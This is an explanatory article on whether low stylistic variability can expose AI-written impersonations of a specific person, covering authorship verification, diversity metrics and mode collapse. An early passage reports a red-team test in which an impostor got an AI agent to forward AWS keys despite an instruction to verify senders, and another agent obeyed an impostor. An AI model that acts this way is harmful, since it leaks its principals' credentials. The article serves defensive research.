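# Can low output variability reveal when an AI is impersonating a specific human?

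## What does a monitor have to decide when a message claims to come from a particular person?

Authorship impersonation means writing a text so that it passes as the work of a particular person, the target. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) traces the practice from medieval political forgeries and literary hoaxes to criminals who sent texts in their victims' names. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easy, since they can take a few of someone's emails and write a new one in a similar style within seconds. One proposed way to catch these imitations is to check how much they vary. The reasoning is that people write unevenly, while a model told to sound like one of them may keep producing the same typical version of that person's writing.

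The proposal matters most where software acts on messages without a person reading them. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it do things like search an inbox or send a file. In June 2026 the security company Varonis described a test in which an attacker posed as a team lead called Dan and asked such an agent for access to a staging environment, a private copy of a system that engineers use for testing. The Next Web reported in *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys* that the agent found the credentials in the inbox and forwarded them in plain text. It did so even when instructed to verify senders first.

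That email could be caught without studying Dan's prose, because it came from an outside Gmail account. Checking accounts and user IDs is the obvious first step, but agents do it inconsistently. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent on the chat service Discord recognized that someone was posing as its owner in one channel, where it compared user IDs, but obeyed an impostor in another.

In a harder case, the email comes from Dan's real address and the request is plausible. The company has a few hundred of Dan's past emails on file. A monitor, meaning a person or a second program that checks messages before the agent acts on them, has little evidence to use except the writing.

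### Where the email could have come from

If a message claims to come from Dan, he may have written it, or another person may have, such as a thief with his password. A language model may have written it for someone with no right to use Dan's name. Or Dan may have told a model what the message should ask for, skimmed the draft and sent it.

Two kinds of test bear on this. Authorship verification decides whether the person who wrote a set of known texts also wrote a questioned one. AI-text detection decides whether a language model produced a text, whoever's name is at the bottom. Suppose, generously, that both tests never make a mistake:

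| Who worded the email | Did Dan approve it? | Verification result | Detection result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Yes | Dan | Human |
| Another person | No | Not Dan | Human |
| A model working for an impostor | No | Not Dan | Model |
| A model working for Dan | Yes | Not Dan | Model |

Verification separates Dan's own wording from everything else. Detection separates people from models. Even together, they give the same pair of answers for a model working for an impostor and a model working for Dan, and that is an awkward place for the gap to fall, since one of these is an attack and the other is an ordinary Tuesday. (Human ghostwriters raise the same problem. If Dan's assistant wrote the email at Dan's request, verification would return "not Dan" and would be right.)

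Linguists distinguished between kinds of authorship well before chatbots. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, follows earlier work in separating the person who writes a text from the person who revises it and the person who signs it off. The distinction mattered in a court case over the US$50 billion that a tribunal in The Hague awarded in 2014 to former owners of the Russian oil company Yukos. Russia contested the award, partly with an authorship analysis which concluded that the tribunal's assistant had written more than half of its sections. Grant co-wrote a critique of that analysis. The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated the award in 2020. It assumed that the assistant had done drafting work, and held that what mattered was the arbitrators' decision to take responsibility for the drafts.

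The same reasoning applies to Dan. A test of style can show at most who worded the email. To find out whether Dan stands behind it, a monitor has to use another method, such as asking him. If Dan rewrote half of a model's draft, even the wording has no single author. Grant argues that attribution makes sense only where one person plausibly wrote the whole text or a specified part of it.

### How a verifier works

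Most verifiers follow the same outline:

1. Collect known texts, here emails that Dan certainly wrote.
2. Take the questioned text, here the request for credentials.
3. Compute a score for how similar the two are in style.
4. Compare the score with a threshold, and accept or reject Dan as the author.

Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. N-gram tracing, a simple method, measures how much the short strings of characters in the questioned text overlap with those in the known texts. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) used strings nine characters long. Another method adds texts by other people and tests whether Dan's emails resemble the questioned one more closely than those texts do. This helps because two business emails can look alike simply by being business emails.

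Newer verifiers use a style embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text. Developers train a neural network on texts by many authors to produce similar lists for texts by the same author, whatever their topic, and dissimilar lists for texts by different authors. The verifier then uses the distance between two texts' lists as its score.

Gupta and Ishihara measured such distances between Amazon reviews of about 700 words each, using LUAR, an embedding model trained on Reddit posts. They compared 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person with 2,144 pairs by different people. The average distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs, and the threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265. At that threshold, a monitor would accept a questioned review at distance 0.22 as the target's and reject one at 0.31.

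The threshold has no meaning outside that set-up. Gupta and Ishihara tried six embedding models on the same collection, and the best threshold ranged from 0.12 for one to 0.40 for another. Grant argues more generally that stylistic distance is a metaphor, with no principled line at which two texts become close enough to share an author. A verifier also has to assume that the known texts represent how the person writes. Dan's project updates may be a poor guide to how Dan writes in a hurry when a server is down. The questioned text may also be too short. Grant cites work suggesting that standard methods perform poorly below 500 words, and a request for a password might be only twenty words long.

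For impersonation, the most important limitation of that test is that its different-author pairs came from strangers reviewing products, none of whom was trying to sound like anyone else. An impostor does try, so how well a verifier separates strangers is a weak guide to how well it detects impostors, which needs to be tested separately.

An AI-text detector tests whether a machine wrote the message, without comparing it to Dan's emails. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable the text is to a language model. In practice, authorship verification and AI detection can overlap. Zeng and Nini suspect that some embedding-based verifiers reject imitations partly because the text looks machine-made, whoever the target is. If so, those verifiers would also reject an email that Dan had a model draft for him.

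### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the monitor flags any message it classifies as an impersonation. It can err by flagging a message Dan wrote or by missing one an impostor wrote, and these errors need to be measured separately.

The false positive rate is the share of genuine texts that the monitor wrongly flags. If Dan writes 1,000 emails and the monitor flags 20 of them, the rate is 2%. The detection rate is the share of impersonations that it correctly flags: 40 out of 50 would be 80%. (Verification papers often count the other way round, with "same author" as the positive answer. Their "true negative rate" on impersonations is the detection rate here.)

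The detection rate and the false-alarm rate mean little without each other, because moving the threshold changes both. A monitor that flags every email detects every impostor but is useless, because it also flags all of Dan's real emails. Tightening the threshold from 0.265 to 0.22 will catch more impostors but also flag more of Dan's real emails.

Researchers compare methods without choosing a threshold by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LUAR reached 0.961 on the Amazon reviews, which means that a random different-author pair was further apart than a random same-author pair about 96% of the time. But AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones no company would tolerate, so a method with a high AUROC can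 still have a poor detection rate at the low false positive rate a working monitor needs.

Forensic scientists prefer to measure how strong the evidence is in the case at hand. They use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If distances of about 0.25 turn up in 8% of comparisons among Dan's own emails and in 2% of comparisons between Dan's emails and other people's, an email at that distance has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of Dan. Zeng and Nini report the logarithm of this ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours the target, negative when it favours someone else, and near zero when it barely favours either.

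The odds that Dan wrote the email depend on both the ratio and the base rate, the share of impersonations among all the messages the monitor checks. A ratio of 4 therefore does not by itself mean odds of four to one that Dan wrote it. If impostors are rare, a mildly suspicious email is still probably Dan's.

### The Starbuck emails

A case with a human impersonator helps show what it takes to imitate someone. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie in Nottingham in the spring of 2010, shortly after their wedding, and soon left the country. He spent the next 31 months travelling and sent her family cheerful updates from her own email account, according to the NZ Herald. He knew her passwords, so every email would have passed a check on the sender's address. Her family believed for nearly three years that she was travelling the world.

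Two forensic linguists, Tim Grant and Jack Grieve, examined the emails. In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) describe how they guarded against confirmation bias by dividing the work and limiting which texts Grieve saw during his analysis. The telling feature was the semicolon. Roemling and Grieve (2024) report in *Forensic Authorship Analysis* that Debbie used semicolons very often in her undisputed emails and Jamie used few. The disputed emails had far more than Debbie had ever used, so by count alone they looked nothing like Jamie's.

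But the semicolons appeared in the grammatical positions where Jamie put his, and Debbie's followed a different pattern. The linguists concluded that he had noticed her habit and deliberately used semicolons more often, but had missed how she used them. Unusually strong outside evidence supports their conclusion. Debbie was dead when the emails were sent, police found a confession on Jamie's laptop, and he pleaded guilty, as Capital FM reported in *Nottingham Man Admits Killing New Wife*.

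Jamie had copied a visible habit but not an idiolect, which is one person's habitual choice of words, phrases, grammar and punctuation. The difference is largely in when a writer makes each choice. A forger can easily notice that a writer likes semicolons but miss that she puts them between full clauses, say, and never between the items of a list. He will then use roughly the right number of semicolons but put them in the wrong places. Much of an idiolect is also in the use of small grammatical words such as "of" and "then", which writers choose mostly without thinking. Some verifiers mask the topic words and analyze only what remains.

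The case makes the method look a little better than it is, because Grant and Grieve had Jamie's own emails and could ask which of two people the disputed emails resembled. Dan's monitor has no suspect's writing to compare, so it has to decide between Dan and everyone else, including models. Grant regards open questions like this as structurally harder.

### Average style and spread

Writers also change with the occasion. Dan is curt with the team, careful with the lawyers and long-winded about budgets. An idiolect therefore has both a typical value on any given measure and a spread around it. Suppose Dan's sentences average 14 words, but some have three words and others have forty. An imitation whose sentences all have 12 to 16 words could match that average and still read unlike his messages.

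That is the hypothesis under test: an imitation may match a person's average style and still lack that person's spread. The shortfall might show within one text, across many texts in the same person's name, or across the different people whom one model imitates. (Jamie Starbuck is no evidence for it, by the way. His semicolons were off on the average too.)

If the hypothesis is right, a monitor could detect some imitations that an ordinary verifier would miss by measuring how much the style varies from one email to the next. A verifier that scores each email by its distance from Dan's typical style gives the best scores to the emails closest to it, which is where a bland and competent imitation would fall. Ten emails in a row that are all that close should look odd, even though no single one does. However, the monitor would need several emails to see this, and an attacker who wants one password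 may send only one. Low variation also would not show whether Dan had given permission, since a model drafting for him could write just as uniformly as one drafting for a thief.

Some early evidence suggests that, by at least one measure, AI imitations can be more varied than the real person's writing, contrary to expectation. When Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people, the imitations repeated their own words less than the real people did.

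## What does low variability mean, and how is it measured?

Zeng and Nini's finding, which seems to count against the hypothesis, concerns how often words recur within a single text. How much Dan's emails differ from one another is a separate question, and the same writing can be varied in one sense and repetitive in the other. Researchers tend to call both "diversity". In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) calls the vocabulary fragmented and distinguishes variety within one response from variety across responses. Dhingra reads earlier work as showing that current models tend to include several viewpoints in one answer but give much the same answer every time.

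For impersonation it helps to keep five quantities apart:

| Quantity | What varies | Data a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | The words within one text | One text of at least 100 words or so, and known texts of similar length |
| Mean and variance of surprisal | How unexpected each word in one text is | One text, known texts, and one language model to score them all |
| Dispersion | The style of several texts in one person's name | Many questioned texts and many known ones, from similar occasions |
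| Separation between imitations | One model's versions of different people | Several imitations of each of several people, all by the same model |
| Similarity of repeated answers | One model's answers to one prompt | The prompt, the model, and the freedom to run it many times |

Dan's monitor can compute lexical diversity and surprisal as soon as a long enough email arrives. It could measure separation only if the same attacker targeted several colleagues with the same model. It can't measure the similarity of repeated answers, because it has no access to the impostor's prompt. At best, it could run its own experiments with a guessed prompt.

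### Within one text

The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. But the ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" and "of" recur. A 50-word note will usually have a higher ratio than a 700-word review, whoever wrote them.

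There are two common repairs. The moving-average version takes the ratio in every run of, say, 50 consecutive words and averages the results. The other is the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), which works like this:

1. Go through the text word by word, updating the type-token ratio.
2. When the ratio drops to 0.72, count one and start again from the next word.
3. Divide the number of words in the text by the final count.
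4. Repeat from the last word to the first, and average the two scores.

A 300-word email that reaches the threshold four times forwards and five times backwards scores 75 one way and 60 the other, so its MTLD is 67.5. Higher means more diverse. The score is unstable on very short texts. *PSI-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots that play patients with depression, leaves out any conversation with fewer than 100 words or word fragments from the patient for this reason, and a twenty-word request for a password would fail the same test. (Some other measures run the opposite way, which makes tables easy to misread. Simpson's index, one of several in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), is the chance that two words drawn at random from a text are the same word, so a lower value means more diversity.)

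Surprisal depends on the order of the words as well as which words they are. A scoring model, which need not be the model that wrote the text, gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Then, for a text of n words:

- Surprisal of word t: S(t) = −log P(word t, given all earlier words)
- Mean surprisal: M = [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)] / n
- Variance of surprisal: V = [(S(1) − M)² + … + (S(n) − M)²] / (n − 1)

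Two four-word phrases can have the same perplexity but different variances in surprisal. If every word in the first phrase has probability 1/4, each has a surprisal of 2, using base-2 logarithms. If three words in the second phrase have probability 1/2 and the last has probability 1/32, the surprisals are 1, 1, 1 and 5. Both phrases have a mean surprisal of 2 and therefore a perplexity of 4, but their sample variances are 0 and 4.

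Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, build a detector on the idea that an average can hide variation in surprisal. They measure the variance and also how surprisal changes from each word to the next, because the variance alone would be the same whether the surprising words came in one burst or at regular intervals.

### Across several texts

The proposal to detect an impostor from the similarity of ten consecutive emails depends on measuring their dispersion. A monitor first converts each email into a single number, such as its mean sentence length, or a list of numbers, such as a style embedding. For single numbers, it can compute the variance. For embeddings, it usually computes either the average distance between all pairs of texts or the average distance from each text to the centroid, which is the average of all the embeddings.

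Gupta and Ishihara computed both, and also used dispersion to pick their targets. From 2,144 reviewers, they chose the 100 whose own reviews were most alike, then kept each person's six most typical reviews. The average distance between two of those reviews by the same person was 0.131, against 0.197 for an ordinary same-author pair. This selection suits a test of whether a model can copy a style, since a consistent writer has a clear style to copy. But it makes the collection poorly suited to detecting imitations that vary too little, because the real people in it also vary unusually little.

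Measured variability also depends on the formula. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, measure variability as the standard deviation of the distances to the centroid. Suppose ten texts all lie 3 units from the centroid, each in a different direction. Their average distance is 3, but the standard deviation of the distances is zero. A widely scattered set of texts could therefore count as having no variability.

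Separation between imitations is how well readers or software can tell apart the different people one model imitates, such as Dan, the finance director and a customer in Leeds. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this. They had language models play eight invented customer types, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, in conversations with customer-service bots. They counted strings of two to four characters in everything the simulated customer wrote, giving extra weight to strings that were rarer in the rest of the collection, and then compared every pair of conversations. The score is an AUROC, here the chance that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas.

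Text scores ranged from 0.403 to 0.670, so even the best model's characters overlapped a good deal. Several scores fell below the chance level of 0.5, probably because of the study's design. Each persona went through the same five scenarios, so two conversations by the same persona never shared a scenario, while one in five pairs from different personas did. If the personas made no difference and a shared scenario always made two conversations more alike, the AUROC would be 4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 0 = 0.4, almost exactly the lowest score in the study. Konnelly and colleagues say that reusing the scenarios cancels out topic, but it seems to do so only in part, and the true floor lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5.

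The scores show whether a model can write in more than one voice, but not how well it imitates a specific human, because none of those personas was a real person.

Most headlines about AI sameness are based on the similarity of repeated answers. Researchers usually measure this by giving a model the same prompt many times, computing an embedding of each answer and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs, where 1 means the embeddings point the same way. These embeddings, unlike style embeddings, mostly capture what a text is about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported that the metaphors fell into two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

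Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined the baseline for such similarities. The original baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, whose typical similarity is about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt will be fairly similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues put the similarity of such pairs at 0.70 to 0.72, and found that 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had treated as convergence. The pairs that *Artificial Hivemind* had tested for convergence passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

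They also measured the effective number of ideas, which is the exponential of −Σ p ln p, where p is each idea's share of the total. Two equally common ideas give 2, and a single idea gives 1. In their 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The effective number was 6.23 overall, but 1.86 among answers that settled on one metaphor instead of offering several. It is unknown whether that is low compared with human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, they suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

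### Measures that disagree

Lexical diversity and surprisal, which measures how improbable words are under a language model, can rank the same two sentences in opposite orders. "Please let me know if you have any further questions" has ten different words, so its type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) is 1, the maximum. But a language model trained on business email would assign nearly all of those words a high probability, so the sentence has low surprisal. "The ferret invoiced the other ferret" repeats two of its six words, which lowers its ratio, but it is far less predictable.

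Unnatural writing can score high for lexical diversity. In an extreme case from Zanotto and Aroyehun's data, an open model called MPT-30B produced texts of about 190 words with an average type-token ratio of 1.00 when a setting penalised repetition. This means the texts repeated virtually no words, not even "the". Without the penalty, the ratio was 0.20, and human texts averaged 0.64.

A set of texts can also have more variety within each text but less variety across texts. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave one essay question from an English test to 240 people, in eight groups of thirty, and to four ChatGPT models, thirty times each. An average run of 50 words contained about 38 or 39 different words in the human essays and between 41 and 45 in the models' essays. But the models' scores varied less from essay to essay,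 with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 for each model, compared with 1.6 to 2.1 within each human group.

Essay length varied more for the o4-mini model than for people, with a standard deviation of 84 words compared with at most 52 in any human group. Other measures in the same table make ChatGPT look uniform, so the conclusion depends on which measure is used.

Each human group in this comparison pools thirty different writers, whose essays probably differ more than thirty essays by one of them would, so a model may vary less than the group and still vary as much as Dan. Zanotto and Aroyehun's collection of almost 468,000 texts has the same problem because it doesn't identify the human authors. They found that human texts varied more than machine texts on ten linguistic features, such as sentence length and emotional vocabulary, but that the chat models varied about as much as the humans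 on style embeddings.

Dispersion can also be low when separation is high. If a model had one fixed caricature of each person, its imitations of Dan would all be alike, so their dispersion would be close to zero. They would still be easy to tell apart from its imitations of the finance director, so separation would be close to 1. The model's output would be homogeneous within each character but not across characters.

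### Dan's sentence lengths

Suppose five of Dan's known emails have mean sentence lengths of 8, 21, 14, 5 and 17 words, and five questioned emails have means of 13, 14, 12, 15 and 11. Both sets average 13, so a monitor that compares only averages would not detect a difference.

The variance is the sum of each email's squared difference from 13, divided by four, one less than the number of emails. Dan's differences are −5, 8, 1, −8 and 4. Their squares add up to 170, so his variance is 42.5. For the questioned emails, the squares add up to 10, so the variance is 2.5. Dan's is 17 times as large. With five emails on each side, the F-test, the standard test for comparing two variances, flags any ratio above about 6.4 if the monitor accepts a 5% false positive rate, so it would easily flag these emails.

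Now suppose the five questioned emails are Dan's own Monday updates. They go to the same people, have the same three headings and take him ten minutes each. Their mean sentence lengths are 12, 13, 15, 13 and 12, so the average is again 13 and the variance is 1.5, lower than the imitation's. The test would wrongly flag Dan's own emails as an imitation.

The test detects whether one set of emails covers a narrower range than the other. A narrower range could come from an impostor using a bland model, or from the real person writing routine emails such as Monday updates. The monitor could compare Monday updates only with earlier Monday updates, but it would need enough of them on file, and they make up only a small part of the few hundred known emails.

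### How many emails a variance test needs

The example used a seventeenfold difference, which is very large. The number of texts needed to detect a smaller difference is easiest to estimate using the logarithm of the variance. If the underlying numbers follow a bell curve, the log of a variance computed from n texts has a sampling variance of roughly 2/(n − 1). The difference between the logs for two sets of n texts has twice that sampling variance, 4/(n − 1), so its standard error is roughly 2/√(n − 1).

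Let R be the true ratio between the two variances. A one-sided test with a 5% false positive rate flags a difference once it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For the test to do so 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power, and here it is the detection rate), the true difference has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond that line. So:

- ln R = (1.645 + 0.842) × 2/√(n − 1)
- n = 1 + 4 × 2.487² / (ln R)², or about 1 + 24.7 / (ln R)²

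With a 5% false alarm rate, detecting a twofold difference (ln R = 0.693) requires about 53 texts on each side, and detecting a fourfold difference requires about 14. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% raises these numbers to about 85 and 22.

A large archive helps only somewhat. Even with 300 known emails from Dan, the monitor needs about 30 questioned emails to detect a twofold difference and 8 to detect a fourfold one. With only five emails on each side, an exact calculation gives a detection rate of about 14% for a twofold difference. Five on each side are enough only when the real person varies about sixteen times as much as the imitation.

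These figures are optimistic. Many people send mostly short emails and occasionally a very long one, and such extremes make variance much harder to estimate. If the data have an excess kurtosis of 2 (a measure of how often extreme values occur, zero for a bell curve), the required number of texts roughly doubles. The calculation also assumes that each email is an independent sample of Dan's habits, but ten replies in one thread are related to each other.

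This is less of a problem for surprisal, because a single 300-word email provides 300 values. That makes the variance within the email fairly easy to estimate, but we can't tell from it whether the next email will be just like this one.

### What else changes the numbers

Length affects more than the type-token ratio. Suppose Dan's sentences and the imitation's have the same variance, 64. The mean of four sentences then has a variance of 16 from chance alone, and the mean of sixteen has a variance of 4. If Dan writes four-sentence emails and the model writes sixteen-sentence ones, Dan will seem to vary four times as much from email to email. In Konnelly and colleagues' more detailed set-up, bots that drew out longer conversations also tended to get more distinguishable personas, with a correlation of 0.79, though there were only five bots. The usual precaution is to cut every text to the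 same length. Zeng and Nini did this, as did Gupta and Ishihara.

The effect of topic is harder to remove. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), three language models rewrote 96 accounts of the same Paris bus journey in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. The genuine passages came from one novel by each author and ranged over many subjects, so their spread was not a fair baseline for the imitations. The researchers instead used the spread of the 96 source texts, which also stick to the bus journey. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite a single source text for all the targets in each genre. This is a sensible way to test verifiers, but any sameness across those imitations could come from the shared source.

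Genre affects variability, and the ranking of genres can change with the measure. Zanotto and Aroyehun found that poetry was the most variable of their eight genres by linguistic features but less variable than the others by style embeddings. An archive that mixes Dan's contracts with his chat messages will have a large dispersion mostly because the genres differ, and nearly any set of emails will look uniform by comparison.

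Surprisal is confounded by the choice of scoring model, because the same word can have high surprisal under one model and low surprisal under another. Basani and Chen used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The name of Dan's internal project would always have high surprisal under GPT-2, but low surprisal under a model trained on the company's emails. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 also multiplies the variance of surprisal by about 2.1, which would look just like the twofold difference that takes 53 emails a side to detect. Style embeddings aren't interchangeable either, so the best threshold in Gupta and Ishihara's benchmark shifted from one embedding to the next.

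So a raw figure for variability means little without a human figure from the same procedure. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) includes a human baseline by dividing the gap between model and human writing by the normal variation between two consecutive chunks of human text. It also notes that a model whose text is much more homogeneous than the human original has failed to simulate human writing. For Dan's monitor, though, consecutive chunks would be too strict a baseline, because two halves of one email share a subject, a recipient and a mood, while two emails written a month apart may share none of these.

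## Why might a language model vary less than people do?

A monitor needs some reason to expect that imitations of Dan will vary less than Dan does, whatever baseline it uses. The usual reason is mode collapse, a model's tendency to return a few typical outputs where many different ones would be acceptable. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, in most cases eight times each, and 95% of the answers were "oak". When researchers asked American students a similar question around 2004, 31% of the students said oak first.

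Developers build a chatbot in several stages, and most of the argument is about which stage does the narrowing.

### Predicting and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives every possible next token a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

- P(token i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … ], summing over the whole vocabulary

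The probability of a text longer than one token is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In an example from *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026), "umbrella" consists of two tokens, so its probability is the probability of "um" times the probability of "brella" after "um".

In pretraining, developers adjust the model on an enormous collection of text to lower its cross-entropy, the average surprisal of each next token. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 70% of writers follow "Kind" with "regards", the best prediction gives "regards" a probability of 70%, and a model that gave it 100% would do worse. So a perfectly pretrained model would vary as much as the people who wrote its training text. Jo used the same loss to train a small Llama model on the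 distribution of Americans' answers to opinion polls. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its distribution and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match.

A program produces text by drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Two settings commonly change how the token is drawn. Temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach p.

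Suppose a model gives four ways of signing off an email probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%. Applied to the original probabilities, a top-p of 0.9 removes the rarest sign-off. The model makes hundreds of such draws to write a 300-word email, so low settings can make a varied model's output repetitive. But models also repeat themselves at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training probably reduces variety too.

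### Turning a predictor into an assistant

After pretraining, the base model can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. The loss is normally still cross-entropy, so the model's outputs now move towards the same spread as the example answers. That spread is small if the answers came from only a few sources.

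Training examples can leave specific traces. Many models tell stories about lighthouses and people called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the researchers Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Next, developers train the chatbot on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements as a numerical score, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A newer kind of reinforcement learning bases the reward on something a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

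### Small rewards, large differences

Training only for reward could wreck the model's other abilities, so developers often add a KL penalty, a charge for drifting from the original model. The goal is then to maximise:

- average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the new model's probability for each answer, π_ref is the original model's, and β sets the price of drifting. KL is the sum of π(y) × ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over all answers y, and it is zero when the two models agree. The best possible solution, known as the optimal policy, is:

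- π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute the formula back into the goal, which then becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The new model affects only the second term, and that term is at its best, zero, when π equals π\*.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers, a and b, under this policy. Z cancels, leaving:

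- π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

A small gap in reward therefore becomes a large gap in probability. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write two versions of an email, and they receive rewards of 0.80 and 0.75, a difference in quality that Dan's colleagues might not notice. If β is 0.05, the better version becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. If β is 0.005, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

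Equal rewards don't restore variety either. The exponential is then 1, so the ratio stays the same as in the original model, and a good phrase that was rare remains rare whatever β is.

Despite the paper's title, the penalty isn't quite the cause of the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimal policy to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the original model could give keeps a probability above zero. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. A version with a probability of one in 22,000 is still possible, but a monitor that reads ten emails will almost certainly not see it.

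The formula describes the result of ideal training, which real training doesn't fully reach, so we can't use it to work out how narrow any particular chatbot is. But there is some evidence that the formula matters in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues raised the rewards of good answers that the original model rarely gave, so that the optimal policy spread out over all the good ones. The trained models gave more varied answers without getting worse.

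### People like typical text

The formula takes the reward as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings already lean towards the typical, since psychologists have long found that people favour what is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as:

- r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

The score has two parts, plus a noise term. The first part is how useful the answer really is. The second is a bonus for being typical, using the base model's probability as a proxy.

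To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but raters still tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, each ± 0.07.

Putting this reward into the optimal policy gives:

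- π\*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, only the power γ affects their relative probabilities, and it works like a lower temperature that doesn't appear in the settings. With γ = 3, the probabilities of the four sign-offs go from 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% to about 80%, 17%, 2% and less than 0.1%. Most emails have many acceptable wordings, so a model writing as Dan is choosing among answers that are roughly equally useful.

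I wouldn't — the size of γ in real systems is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer, so it can't use their value of 0.57 directly. The pairs were also matched only on correctness, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for clear text, and clarity does make text more useful.

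### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

To find out where variety disappears, researchers need a model from each stage of training, which companies rarely release. Olmo 3 is an exception. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of it, all with about seven billion parameters:

- the base model
- three stages of Think, which reasons in writing before it answers
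- three stages of Instruct, which answers directly
- six versions of RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning

They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions of value. Their four metrics measured variety in wording, distance in meaning, logical disagreement between answers, and the effective number of different answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, in percentage points averaged over the tasks.

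| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training and ended up about equally narrow. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, where its training answers came from only two other models. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources and lost more during DPO. This difference may explain why earlier studies disagree. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removes little when SFT has left little to remove. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because Instruct's training started from the Think model after SFT and the two datasets differ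 in other ways.

RL-Zero is an apparent exception to the theory, since it stayed varied despite plenty of reinforcement learning. But its training used no KL penalty and mostly rewarded answers for meeting a definite standard. Where all correct answers earn the same reward, the training goal doesn't favour one over another. RL-Zero's variety also came with lower accuracy, as it solved 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

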